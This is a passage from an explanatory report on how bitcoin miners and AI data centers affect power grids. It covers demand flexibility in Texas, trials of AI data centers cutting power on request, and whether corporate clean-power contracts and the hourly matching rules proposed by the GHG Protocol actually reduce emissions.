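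The Texas Tribune's *Texan Bitcoin miners profit by using less electricity* (2024) quotes both sides of the resulting argument. Lee Bratcher of the Texas Blockchain Council said that miners use excess power overnight and switch off when power is scarce. Mandy DeRoche of Earthjustice called the rewards "so lucrative and unfair". Both have a point, because other customers are better off if an existing mine stops in a heat wave than if it runs, but without the mine they would not have to pay anyone to stop using that power.

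### How much miners actually stopped

In *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022), Menati, Zheng and colleagues used five-minute readings from 20 large flexible users in Texas, nearly all of them miners. They calculated the correlation of mining demand with the price of power and with the grid's net load. Net load usually means demand minus wind and solar output, though they also describe it as total load. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly together, −1 that one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 that they have no straight-line relationship.

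| Correlation between | January 2021 to October 2022 | 7 to 21 July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and price | −0.042 | −0.517 |
| Mining and net load | 0.067 | −0.757 |
| Other demand and price | 0.009 | 0.378 |
| Other demand and net load | 0.922 | 0.971 |

During two weeks of extreme heat, miners' electricity demand clearly moved in the opposite direction to everyone else's. Over the whole period, it was almost unrelated to price or net load. The weak overall relationship is weaker evidence of inflexibility than it looks, because mining's rapid growth hides short-term changes in demand and a few enormous price spikes distort any correlation with price.

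*Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) accounts for growth in mining demand by measuring how far each region's demand fell below the highest level it had already reached outside summer afternoons. Between noon and 7 p.m. from June to September, the fall was about 9 percent in 2021 and 39 percent in 2022. Miners stayed close to full power until the electricity price passed a threshold, then began to stop.

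The threshold depends on hashprice, the daily revenue from a given amount of computing power. When hashprice was in the lowest quarter of its range, a 10 percent rise in the power price cut mining by about 5 percent in the hours when miners were responding. At the median it cut mining by 3 percent, and in the top quarter by almost nothing. Majumder concludes that a grid operator who treats miners as a stable reserve may overestimate how much power they will give up. His data end in 2022 and cover only regional totals, so he can't tell which companies stopped mining or what their contracts required.

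Transmission charges seem to influence when miners cut back as much as the price of electricity does. Majumder and colleagues noticed that miners cut back as strongly in June, August and September of 2022 as in July, although prices were much lower than in July. Slides from Majumder (2024) also show that facilities responded inconsistently to the same high prices, sometimes faster than the reserves that ERCOT uses to keep the grid in balance. A mine that cuts its demand without warning is a problem for the grid operator, though a smaller one than a mine that does not cut its demand at all.

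### Hot afternoons and windless evenings

Miners can fairly claim that they make room for other customers in an emergency. In a simulation by Menati and colleagues, adding 10 GW of mining that never stopped left the Texas grid short of power for about 25 hours a year. If the miners stopped for those hours, the shortage went away. With twice as much wind and solar and a fifth more ordinary demand, the miners would need to stop for nearly 200 hours, which is still only about 2 percent of the year.

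Emissions depend on far more hours than the emergencies alone, because wind and solar often fall short without causing one. On a calm October evening, power may cost only $40 a megawatt-hour, and a miner earning $175 has no reason to stop. The charge for power lines doesn't give the miner a reason either, because the peaks that set it usually fall between 4 and 6 p.m. in summer, when Texas's solar panels are still generating power.

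Summer afternoons make up about 850 hours a year, so going by the 2022 figures, a 39 percent cut in those hours roughly equals 330 hours at full power, or just under 4 percent of a mine's yearly consumption. Emissions would fall by a similar share. In Bruno and colleagues' model, miners who always comply remove about nine-tenths of the emissions that mining would otherwise add. Actual miners have shown the kind of flexibility that prevents blackouts, but very little of the kind this model depends on.

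Menati and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their simulated grid, where flexibility had no significant effect on emissions per megawatt-hour. They also found that putting a mine near wind and solar farms does not guarantee low emissions. At two such sites, emissions per megawatt-hour were close to the grid average, while at a site with low power prices they were less than half the average. A low local price, unlike nearness to a wind farm, is a sign that cheap plants have power they cannot send elsewhere.

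Menati and colleagues found that flexible miners left power prices almost unchanged, but this hopeful result assumes that the miners run only when power costs less than $40. Miners acting in their own interest keep running until the price is much higher.

### What an AI data center can pause

Some mining companies are now converting their sites to AI computing. Riot Platforms (2026) reported that a data center it leases to the chip designer AMD is already operating. Lancium, the developer of the Abilene campus, has patented a way to turn a site's demand up or down in as little as five seconds, according to NBC DFW. Lancium's president said that bitcoin mining was the only kind of computing that suited this method in 2018.

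A bitcoin miner can stop at any moment and lose only time. AI computing jobs vary in how easily they can be interrupted or delayed. Training a model takes weeks or months on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) working together, but the operator can save the model's state at a checkpoint and resume from there. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with extra training, can be paused the same way. Batch jobs, such as summarizing a million documents overnight, can also wait. Chatbot queries cannot be delayed for hours because users expect prompt answers.

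Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that training accounts for about 30 percent of the electricity a model uses in a year and answering requests for about 60 percent. Some requests can wait, so the share of electricity use that can't be delayed is lower than 60 percent, but that share could grow as more people use AI.

Operators can also slow chips down without stopping them. Running a GPU below full power often reduces its output by a smaller percentage than its electricity use. Operators can send requests to a data center in another city, which takes pressure off the local grid, though a power plant near the second data center then has to supply the electricity.

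### Trials in Phoenix, London and Virginia

The first published field trial took place in Phoenix in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports how Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues tested software from Emerald AI, the company most of them work for, on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data center. They sorted jobs into four levels, which could lose at most 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent of their speed over several hours. On two days of high demand, the software cut power by 25 percent for three hours without exceeding those limits. It succeeded in all 33 experiments.

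The mix of work was favorable, but not extremely so. In one of the four mixes, urgent requests occupied 14 of the 32 machines. To cut total power by a quarter, the software would have to cut the power of the other 18 by about 44 percent, assuming all 32 drew the same amount. The team measured only the GPUs' power, so the results leave out cooling and other equipment.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test in London on 96 newer GPUs drawing 130 kilowatts. Over five days, the UK's National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning, based on real events, including the surge in demand when football viewers put the kettle on. The software cut power by 30 percent within 40 seconds and by 40 percent in about a minute. It also held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours.

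The London cluster also successfully followed a signal that tracked the grid's carbon emissions every five minutes, drawing less power when the supply was dirtier. Emissions depend on this kind of flexibility. However, the jobs that Williams and colleagues list were training, fine-tuning and batch work, with no live requests. In a separate test, they moved 10 percent of live requests from Virginia to Illinois while the Virginia grid was under strain.

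These trials are good evidence that the technology works, but weaker evidence that it would work across an entire data center. The London cluster drew about one nine-thousandth of the 1.2 GW planned for the first stage at Abilene, and no paying customer had to accept a delay to a large training run.

### What an idle megawatt-hour costs

Whether companies will use this ability depends on what they lose by stopping. A miner loses the revenue from each megawatt-hour it would have used, which for the best machine of 2022 was between $155 and $607, according to Bruno and colleagues. Mining has since become more competitive. A reward of $40 million a day, spread over electricity use of 138 TWh a year, is about $106 per megawatt-hour.

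The same calculation for AI uses the rent a GPU earns. The London cluster drew 130 kilowatts for 96 GPUs, or about 1.35 kilowatts per GPU, including the surrounding equipment. A GPU that rents for $1 an hour therefore earns about $740 per megawatt-hour of electricity used. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, but recent chips have usually rented for a few dollars an hour.

| Use of the electricity | Revenue per megawatt-hour |
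|---|---|
| Mining, bitcoin at $17,602 | $155 |
| Mining, bitcoin at $68,990 | $607 |
| GPU rented at $1 an hour | $740 |
| GPU rented at $3 an hour | $2,200 |
| GPU rented at $5 an hour | $3,700 |

An operator who rents out a GPU for $3 an hour has little reason to care about the price of power. At $50 a megawatt-hour, the GPU's electricity costs about 7 cents an hour. Electricity would cost as much as the rental brings in only if the price reached about $2,200 a megawatt-hour, and Texas prices rise above that in only a handful of hours in a bad year.

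The table overstates the loss in some cases. If a job can finish later on chips that would otherwise have been idle, the delay may cost almost nothing. Slowing chips is also cheaper than stopping them. If a 25 percent cut in power reduces the work done by 10 percent, the operator loses about $890 for each megawatt-hour saved, still more than a miner loses.

Suppose a combined-cycle gas plant supplies the extra demand and power costs $27 a megawatt-hour. A miner who earns $155 per megawatt-hour and stops gives up $128 to avoid about a third of a ton of carbon dioxide, or $380 a ton. At $106 of revenue the cost is about $230 a ton, and for the GPU rented at $3 an hour it is about $6,500. All three are higher than the $190 of damage per ton that Papp and colleagues assumed. Unless the work can wait for free, paying AI companies to match their power use to the wind is a very expensive way to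 cut emissions, and building batteries or more wind farms would almost certainly be cheaper.

AI companies have one strong reason to be flexible: it could get them connected to the grid sooner. Cutting demand by 25 percent for 200 hours a year would cost the $3 operator at most about $110,000 per megawatt of data center. Opening one month earlier would bring in $1.6 million per megawatt, enough to cover nearly 15 years of those cuts.

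### A hundred gigawatts, with brief cuts

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand American grids could accept if new users agreed to brief cuts. Power companies build for the busiest hours of the year, so much of their equipment stands idle the rest of the time. The study took nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid regions, which cover 95 percent of the country's peak. For each region, it added a constant new load L to the existing demand Dₜ and asked how often the total would exceed P, the highest demand that the region had already met in that season. The share of its electricity that the new user would have to give up is:

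cut = Σₜ max(0, Dₜ + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

A computer then found the largest L that kept this share below a chosen limit.

| Share of yearly use given up | New demand the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Ninety-eight gigawatts is more than ERCOT's record demand of 85.5 GW. Norris and colleagues call this a first-order estimate because they left out the limits of power lines and the time that plants need to start. They also say they may have underestimated the room for new demand, since operators keep plants in reserve beyond those needed to meet the highest past demand.

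The trials fall short of what the estimate requires. Colangelo and colleagues write that cuts of roughly 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year could make room for as much as 100 GW. A 25 percent cut matches the average depth in the 0.5 percent case, but new users would have to cut their demand by more than 25 percent in about 40 percent of the hours with a cut, and by more than half in about 12 percent. A data center that can only manage 25 percent would need batteries or generators in those hours.

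The 98 GW would use about 850 TWh a year, around a fifth of all US electricity. Coal and gas plants would have to provide most of it until new plants opened. If gas supplied all of it at 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, emissions would rise by about 340 million tons a year. Nobody expects 98 GW to arrive at once with no new construction, but this kind of flexibility lets data centers open before the clean plants meant to serve them, and it reduces the need to build new plants of any sort.

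S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025) reports that Doug Lewin of the University of Texas sees signs that data centers in the state have already begun to avoid the peak in electricity demand. He observed that Texas's minimum demand in the summer of 2025 was 5 to 8 percent higher than a year before, while its maximum was not higher. He may be right, but the peak depends heavily on the weather, and the record he compares it with dates from a stretch of 2023 when daily highs averaged above 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Miners avoiding the charge for power lines would also produce this pattern.

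### Rules that trade flexibility for a connection

Regulators and utilities have started to offer easier grid connections to large users who can cut their demand when needed. ERCOT introduced an interim process in 2022 for large users who wanted to connect within two years, and had proposed to let controllable users, whose demand it can direct within agreed limits, connect more megawatts. By 2023, more than 750 MW of mining had registered as controllable. In California, the utility PG&E offers faster connections to users who will cut back when the local grid is full. A Texas law passed in June 2025 requires new users of 75 MW or more to be able to disconnect in an emergency, and orders a review of the charge for power lines.

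The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a service in the Great Plains grid region that gives large users power without guaranteeing it at all times, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered grid operators to justify their rules on connecting large users. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find any (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Five operators had submitted new rules by 19 November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

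Companies have signed some contracts without waiting for regulators. In August 2025 Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are short of power. Emerald AI, Google and the chip maker NVIDIA have also formed an alliance to promote flexible data centers, according to *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026). But Trabish (2026) found in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that data centers and utilities still lack common operating guidelines.

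The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center behind the 2025 estimate, defines flexibility as a binding and enforceable commitment to reduce use on request. Without one, a company could connect to the grid early by promising to cut back, then decide its chips were too valuable to shut off. Even a binding commitment may not last. Norris and colleagues explain that users who pay for guaranteed service would accept cuts only until the utility finishes upgrading the lines.

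### Batteries and generators on site

Under the Nicholas Institute's definition, a data center can keep its commitment by switching to its own batteries or generators instead of pausing its chips, and the effect is the same for the grid operator.

A data center that replaces grid power with its own generators still causes emissions. Suppose a 100 MW data center gives up 0.5 percent of its yearly grid use, as in the 98 GW case, and covers the gap with diesel generators. They would produce about 4,400 megawatt-hours a year and emit roughly 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as the grid's peaking plants would have emitted or a little more. This is small for a site that uses 870,000 megawatt-hours a year. The neighbors might care more, because the generators would run on hot afternoons, when the air is often already bad. On-site gas turbines that run all year, as the ones at Abilene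 could, would emit as a power plant does, even if the site is called flexible.

Batteries are more promising because they let the operator cut demand without slowing any chips, so the high cost of idling no longer matters. Cutting half the data center's demand for two hours, about the average length in the Duke estimate, takes 100 megawatt-hours of storage, which the operator can charge at midday with cheap solar power. Data centers already own batteries to cover power failures, but *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) notes that this role limits what those batteries can do for the grid. A company that wants both backup power and flexible demand would have to buy more.

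Running the same data center through two windless winter days would take 4,800 megawatt-hours of storage, 48 times as much, and the company would use it only a few times a year. Few companies would buy that much when a gas plant can supply the same hours for far less.

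## Long contracts, and when buying clean power adds any

The best reason to expect AI to do more for clean power than mining did is that some AI companies pay well above the market price and can commit to buying a plant's power for 15 or 20 years. Banks expect these companies to last that long, and miners could rarely offer plant developers the same assurance. Square imagined miners as buyers of leftover power, while Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy power from reactors that have yet to be restarted or built.

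### What a 20-year promise is worth to a bank

A power purchase agreement is a long contract to buy a plant's output at an agreed price. Technology companies often sign a "virtual" version, in which the buyer never receives the electricity. The plant sells its power on the local market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If the agreed price is $45 a megawatt-hour and the market price is $30, the buyer pays the plant's owner $15. If the market price is $60, the owner pays the buyer $15. The plant earns $45 either way. The buyer also gets a certificate for each megawatt-hour, a tradable record that lets its holder claim the power as clean.

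Steady income matters because nearly all of a solar farm's costs come before it sells any power. A 100 MW farm might cost $88 million to build and earn $8 million a year after running costs. With a fixed price, a bank might require $1.30 of income for every dollar of repayment, and at 6 percent interest over 20 years it would lend about $71 million. If the income depends on the market, the bank might require $2 for every dollar and lend only $46 million. The owner then has to find $42 million instead of $17 million, and some projects will not go ahead.

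The value of such a contract depends on the buyer's ability to pay. Compute North, which developed the mine at the King Mountain wind farm, filed for bankruptcy in September 2022, the year mining began there. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed that December. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, and Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company are rated not far below that.

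AI companies can also afford plants that are too expensive for other buyers. Paying an extra $30 a megawatt-hour for clean power would take 1.4 percent of the revenue from a GPU rented at $3 an hour, compared with 28 percent of a miner's revenue. For a 1 GW data center, the extra comes to about $240 million a year, a large sum for a reactor developer.

Standard grid models leave out the financing effect because they assume that any profitable plant finds a lender. In a study that Meta sponsored, the consultancy E3 (2024) therefore looked at the financing of real projects alongside its model. The industry's point is fair, since the models could underestimate the effect of a contract.

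The argument applies best to four or five very rich companies. OpenAI and Crusoe don't have decades of profits, so a lender might treat their promises more like a miner's. All AI companies also want power day and night, which a solar contract alone can't supply, and they want it soon. ABC News' *As gas plants rise to power AI, renewable energy allies are fighting* (2026) reports that wind and solar construction cannot keep up with the speed and scale of their demand.

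Their size can also crowd out other buyers. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* quotes John Powers, formerly of the energy company Schneider Electric, who says that fewer businesses signed wind and solar contracts in 2026, partly because data center companies had pushed prices up. If Meta signs for a solar farm that a supermarket chain would otherwise have signed for, the grid gains no additional clean power. Higher prices should also lead developers to start more farms, but it is uncertain how many more while projects wait years to connect to the grid.

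### New is not the same as additional

A clean plant or purchase is additional if it would not have happened without the buyer. Dunkle Werner and Levinson (2025), in *Greenhouse Gases Resulting from Grid-Connected Electricity Demand*, point out that researchers often treat "new" and "additional" as the same, although developers would build many new plants without help from a climate-conscious customer.

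Dunkle Werner and Levinson measured how much this matters using Cambium, a US government model that projects the grid hour by hour in 133 regions. It forecasts that clean plants less than two years old will generate 7.2 percent of American electricity in 2030, even without special purchasing rules. A company could sign contracts with those plants, buy only power generated nearby and in the same hour, and pass every common test of a clean purchase without causing anyone to build a new plant. They calculated that extra demand in the places and hours where such power is available would cause between 69 and 100 percent of the emissions from extra demand in general.

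That estimate applies to buyers small enough to be served by plants already on the way. Seven percent of American electricity is a little over 300 TWh, and the International Energy Agency expects US data centers to use about 440 TWh more by 2035. If AI companies insisted on new, local clean power in every hour for all of that growth, they would outgrow that supply and somebody would have to build more, so their size could help.

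Suppose a company contracts for exactly as much clean power as it uses, and one in five of the plants would not exist without its contract. Then x, the clean generation the company causes per megawatt-hour it consumes, is 0.2. Even if none of the plants would exist without their contracts, x would only reach 1, the break-even point for emissions.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the contract, but there are partial tests. A group of researchers listed several in a complaint to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the main rules for corporate emissions reports. The Protocol published the complaint with a reply from the chair of its standards board (Bassen, 2026). An investment test checks whether the plant would make money without the buyer. A timing test checks whether the contract came before the decision to build. A "first-of-its-kind" test checks whether anyone has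 built such a plant before. The researchers cite a review that recommends combining several tests.

### From old dams to new reactors

The contracts below run roughly from purchases that add least to purchases that could add most. The dates are the companies' own.

| Purchase | Buyer, seller and plant | Size | Announced | First power | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and certificates from old dams | Google and Brookfield: Holtwood and Safe Harbor, Pennsylvania | 670 MW | July 2025 | 1910 and 1931 | Running |
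| Output of a running nuclear plant | Amazon and Talen: Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 MW | June 2025 | 1983 | Running |
| A nuclear plant at risk of closure | Meta and Constellation: Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 MW | June 2025 | 1987 | Running; contract starts in June 2027 |
| A restarted reactor | Microsoft and Constellation: Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | September 2024 | Planned for 2027 | Not yet running |
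| A new solar farm in a busy market | Meta and ENGIE: Swenson Ranch, Texas | 600 MW | October 2025 | Planned for 2027 | Not yet complete |
| A first-of-a-kind reactor | Google, Kairos Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority: Hermes 2, Tennessee | 50 MW | August 2025 | Planned for 2030 | Not yet running |
| A first-of-a-kind geothermal plant | Google and Fervo: Project Red, Nevada | 3.5 MW | 2021 | 2023 | Running |

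The cheapest way to claim clean power is to buy certificates from an old plant separately from its electricity. A dam that has run for a century will go on running whether or not anyone buys its certificates. Companies rarely say which plants their separately bought certificates come from, so Google's contract for the two Pennsylvania dams is the nearest public example. The complaint to the Protocol cites it, along with Amazon's deal at Susquehanna, as a purchase of existing power that may not reduce emissions. Google can reply that the agreement covers dams whose owner will overhaul, upgrade or relicense them. This could keep them running longer, which would matter in the 2040s but makes very little difference now.

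Susquehanna is a simpler case because Amazon, like the miners before it, is taking power from a profitable station, and other plants have to make up the difference. Upgrading an old plant does add power. In January 2026 Meta agreed with the power company Vistra to buy 2,176 MW from two running nuclear plants in Ohio, plus 433 MW that Vistra will add by upgrading those two plants and a third one. About a sixth of that purchase is new power.

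In 2016 the owner of the Clinton reactor announced that it would close the following year, and it stayed open only because Illinois passed a law to subsidize it until mid-2027. Meta's contract starts when the subsidy ends. However, power prices have risen since 2016, and a federal tax credit supports nuclear plants through 2032 if prices fall, so Clinton might well have stayed open for the first few years of the contract without Meta.

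Even so, a modest chance of closure makes the contract valuable. Clinton generates about 9 TWh a year. If there is a one-in-four chance that it would otherwise close, the contract saves about 2.3 TWh of clean power a year on average, more than the 1.3 TWh that the whole Swenson Ranch solar farm would produce. A rule that counts only new plants would exclude Clinton and include Swenson Ranch. The US tax credit for clean hydrogen has roughly this rule, generally requiring plants to be less than 36 months old. The rule is easy to check, but it can exclude plants that would have closed without a contract and include plants that would have been built anyway.

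Three Mile Island Unit 1, which stands beside the reactor that partly melted down in 1979, closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Nobody had moved to reopen it before Microsoft appeared, and analysts think Microsoft agreed to pay far more than the market price for its power. This is the strongest large case that AI companies' contracts add clean power. The main reason for doubt is that the owner of Palisades, a closed nuclear plant in Michigan, set out to restart it with a federal loan and contracts with rural electricity cooperatives. Rising demand might have brought other buyers to Three Mile Island in a few years, in which case Microsoft sped up a restart that would have happened anyway.

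Of the plants still to come, Swenson Ranch probably needed its contract least. Texas added about 20 GW of solar in four years, so a 600 MW project there had other ways to get built. But under a 2025 law, wind and solar projects that started construction after 4 July 2026 lose their federal tax credits unless they are running by the end of 2027. A wind or solar farm due in 2029 is therefore more likely to need a contract to go ahead.

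First-of-a-kind plants most clearly need a committed buyer. In 2023 the developer NuScale and a group of Utah utilities canceled what would have been the first small modular reactor project in the United States, after costs rose and too few utilities signed up for the power. Google's early contract with Fervo produced only 3.5 MW, but it gave the company a working plant to show investors, and Fervo then began a far larger one in Utah, mostly for utility customers. This fits the claim that AI companies can make clean technology cheaper for others. The early plants add little power themselves, though, and the Hermes 2 reactor would generate only about 5 percent of what a 1 GW data center uses.

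Nearly all the plants in the table that already supply AI companies are old, and the large additional ones are not yet running. Companies in a hurry have good reason to buy from plants already connected to the grid. Even so, the miners' record was weaker, because the only new clean plant clearly linked to them had a capacity of 3.8 MW. Swenson Ranch is about 160 times that size, so even a small chance that it was built because of Meta would mean more expected new capacity than the miners' plant.

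### A year's worth of solar, and fourteen hours without it

Most companies that claim to run on clean power use yearly matching, which means buying certificates equal to their total electricity use for the year. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) credits long contracts combined with yearly matching for much of the clean power that companies have paid for so far, but notes that yearly matching ignores when and where they use electricity.

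A 1 GW data center running at 90 percent of capacity draws a steady 900 MW, or about 7.9 TWh a year. Solar farms totaling 3.6 GW and averaging 25 percent of capacity generate the same amount. On a simplified average day, those farms might produce 2,700 MW for six hours, 1,350 MW for four, and nothing for the other fourteen. That adds up to 21,600 MWh, the same amount the data center uses in a day, but the farms cover its demand for only ten hours. During those hours they send a surplus of 12,600 MWh to other customers, and other plants supply the data center with 12,600 MWh over the remaining fourteen.

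So the yearly match is 100 percent, but the hourly match is 42 percent. Google's *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) likewise states that companies with a full yearly match may still rely on carbon-emitting grid power for more than half their demand.

Whether that raises emissions depends on what the surplus replaces. If gas plants run at the margin all day and emit 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the surplus avoids as much at noon as the data center causes at night. But in places with plenty of solar, some of the surplus only displaces power from other solar farms. If a third of it does, the data center adds about 610,000 tons a year. If developers would have built all 3.6 GW anyway, the data center adds the full 3.2 million tons, so additionality matters about five times as much as timing in this example.

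Hourly matching means buying clean power produced in the same hour and on the same grid as the consumption. To do this on an average day, the data center would need batteries holding about 12,600 megawatt-hours, before losses. At around $200 a kilowatt-hour, they would cost $2.5 billion, a noticeable but bearable addition to a site that costs tens of billions. Covering cloudy weeks would require much more storage or a power source that runs at night.

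Google has for years reported the share of its electricity use matched with clean power hour by hour. In 2024 it was 66 percent across its data centers and offices. That share includes clean power that the local grids would have supplied to any customer, so Google's own purchases account for only part of it.

### What the models find

In the best-known comparison, researchers at Princeton University found that hourly matching was the only strategy they studied that consistently lowered emissions across the whole grid, according to Princeton Engineering. They found that yearly matching had almost no effect in the long run.

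Yearly matching fails in such models because buyers choose the cheapest certificates, which come from wind and solar farms at the best sites. The market would have built many of those farms anyway. The farms that are added lower the price of power at noon, which makes the next developer's farm less profitable, so it never gets built. Hourly matching makes buyers pay for clean power in hours when the market supplies too little of it, which requires batteries, extra wind, or plants like Fervo's.

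Factories that make hydrogen from water use a lot of electricity, as large data centers do, and *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) reviews several studies of them. In one, hydrogen made with yearly matching caused more emissions than hydrogen made from natural gas, the usual method, while hourly matching brought emissions close to zero in regions with little competition for good wind and solar sites. In another, the result for yearly matching depended on how the researchers modeled additionality. Yearly matching looks good if they fix the rest of the grid first and then add the buyer's plants, which assumes that every one of those plants is additional, but it looks bad if the buyer's plants compete with everyone else's for sites and customers.

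Competition is the more realistic assumption, although real grids change more slowly than either version of the model. In the models, developers can build any profitable farm at once. A yearly contract could add more clean power than the models predict where projects are waiting for loans. Where projects are waiting for power lines, it may only change which farm gets connected first.

Hourly matching also needs additionality to work. According to the complaint to the Protocol, the Princeton result assumes buyers contract only with newly built plants in their own region. In the hydrogen study that found near-zero emissions, hourly matching had no effect once the researchers dropped the requirement for additional plants.

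EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* finds that hourly matching can reduce emissions, but by how much depends on government incentives, the region and the technology available.

A July 2026 study by Giovanniello and Mallapragada, summarized in NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching*, tested designs for a hydrogen plant in Texas against many years of weather, where earlier studies mostly used one. Hourly matching cost $0.68 to $1.18 more per kilogram of hydrogen than yearly matching, depending on the year, and $1.29 more if the plant had to handle the weather of every year tested. Making a kilogram takes roughly 50 kilowatt-hours, so $1.29 is about $26 per megawatt-hour. A data center would probably pay more, because a hydrogen plant can store its product and pause, which most AI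 work can't do. But even three times as much would be under 4 percent of the revenue from a GPU rented at $3 an hour.

The study also found that matching 80 to 90 percent of hours cost less than matching every hour and kept much of the benefit. In states that already require utilities to buy a lot of renewable power, yearly matching was also cheaper and did nearly as well as hourly matching.

### Two sets of emissions for the same electricity

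The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has required companies to count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways since 2015. The location-based method multiplies a company's use by the average emissions of the grids it draws on. The market-based method goes by its contracts and certificates, so a megawatt-hour with a solar certificate counts as zero. The two can be very far apart:

| Company | Year | By the local grid's mix (million tons) | By contracts (million tons) |
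|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | About 11 | About 3 |
| Microsoft | Fiscal 2024 | 10.0 | 0.26 |
| Meta | 2023 | 5.1 | Less than 0.01 |

Google's contract-based emissions figure is higher than the others, although Google matches all its electricity use with clean power on an annual basis. It has surplus clean power in some parts of the world and too little in others, and the rules don't let one market's surplus cancel another's emissions. The choice of method can also reverse a trend. From 2020 to 2024, Microsoft's emissions from electricity more than doubled when calculated from the grid's mix, but fell by about two-fifths when calculated from its contracts.

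Neither the grid average nor the contract figure measures what a company caused. The grid average ignores contracts, and the contract figure treats power from a restarted reactor the same as power from an old dam. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) notes that standard emission factors do not capture power generated on site, and that natural gas would supply nearly three-quarters of the on-site capacity planned for data centers.

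### The fight over hourly matching

In October 2025 the Protocol proposed to tighten the contract method. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that large organizations would have to match clean power to their use hour by hour and buy it from plants that could plausibly deliver to them. Smaller ones could keep matching by the year. For unmatched hours, a company would have to use the emissions rate of unclaimed power, or of fossil plants if no rate for unclaimed power existed. The solar-matched data center described above reports zero emissions today but might report about 1.8 million tons a year under the proposal.

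The largest technology companies disagree about how to credit clean power purchases. NewClimate Institute (2024), a research group that supports stricter rules, lists Google as a backer of hourly matching and Amazon and Meta as champions of a rival plan called Emissions First, which would credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid anywhere. The rival plan has a serious argument behind it, because a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid avoids about a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while one in sunny California may avoid almost nothing at noon. But under this plan too, a purchase avoids emissions only if the farm is additional.

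In 2026 Apple, Amazon and other companies signed a letter asking the Protocol to make hourly matching optional. According to ESG Today, they argued that a rule that discourages large long-term contracts is "a less effective one". The clothing company Patagonia told Insurance Journal (2026) that it doubted whether it or its suppliers could comply, and expected "a chilling effect on investment in renewable energy". ACORE (2026), a trade group for American renewable energy, also wants the rule to be optional. ACORE and Meta both have an interest in keeping the present rules, because ACORE's members sell the power that companies buy under them and Meta would lose the near-zero figure it reports, but the argument could still be right.

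Their argument depends on how many buyers would stop buying clean power. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of the power bought under yearly matching is additional and 60 percent under hourly matching. Hourly matching then adds more clean power unless five-sixths of purchases disappear. If 40 percent of yearly purchases are additional, losing a third of purchases cancels the gain. Few of the largest buyers are likely to stop, and they matter most. One response to the consultation cited data showing that 7 percent of reporting companies buy more than 76 percent of the electricity.

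The consultation ended in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses. Of the 909 that rated hourly matching, 22 percent supported it and 70 percent gave it little or no support (GHG Protocol, 2026). Support was 12 percent among companies, but 81 percent among software and data firms, some of which would sell the tools for compliance. Academics and nonprofits were almost evenly split. The most common objections were that the rule would discourage buyers and cost too much to administer. A few respondents complained, as the researchers had, that the proposal did not require plants to be new.

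On 14 July 2026 the Protocol's standards board considered two theories of how corporate purchases help. Under one, strict rules on time, place and newness direct money to the plants a grid needs; under the other, easy rules bring in more buyers. A supermajority favored developing a separate measure for each, with different claims attached, according to the minutes (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. GHG Protocol (2026) plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard, written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, at the end of 2028.

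Some changes will come sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now. But it will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their clean power purchases match their use each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Google already tracks its purchases with certificates that record the hour of generation (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

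States have also begun to set their own conditions. Michigan gives large data centers a sales tax exemption only if they reach 90 percent clean energy within six years, and Minnesota and Oregon have told regulators to keep data centers' power supply consistent with state climate goals. These laws could have more effect than a reporting standard, because a company that falls short loses money or electricity. They will add less clean power if data centers can comply by using plants that already serve other customers.

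## What AI demand has done to power plants so far

Most of the clean plants that AI companies have signed up for will open in 2027 or later, but electricity demand is already rising. American data centers used 224 TWh in 2025, 41 TWh more than the year before, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Not all of that increase came from AI, but it was more than the 32 TWh that the 34 largest American bitcoin mines used in the year Guidi and colleagues studied.

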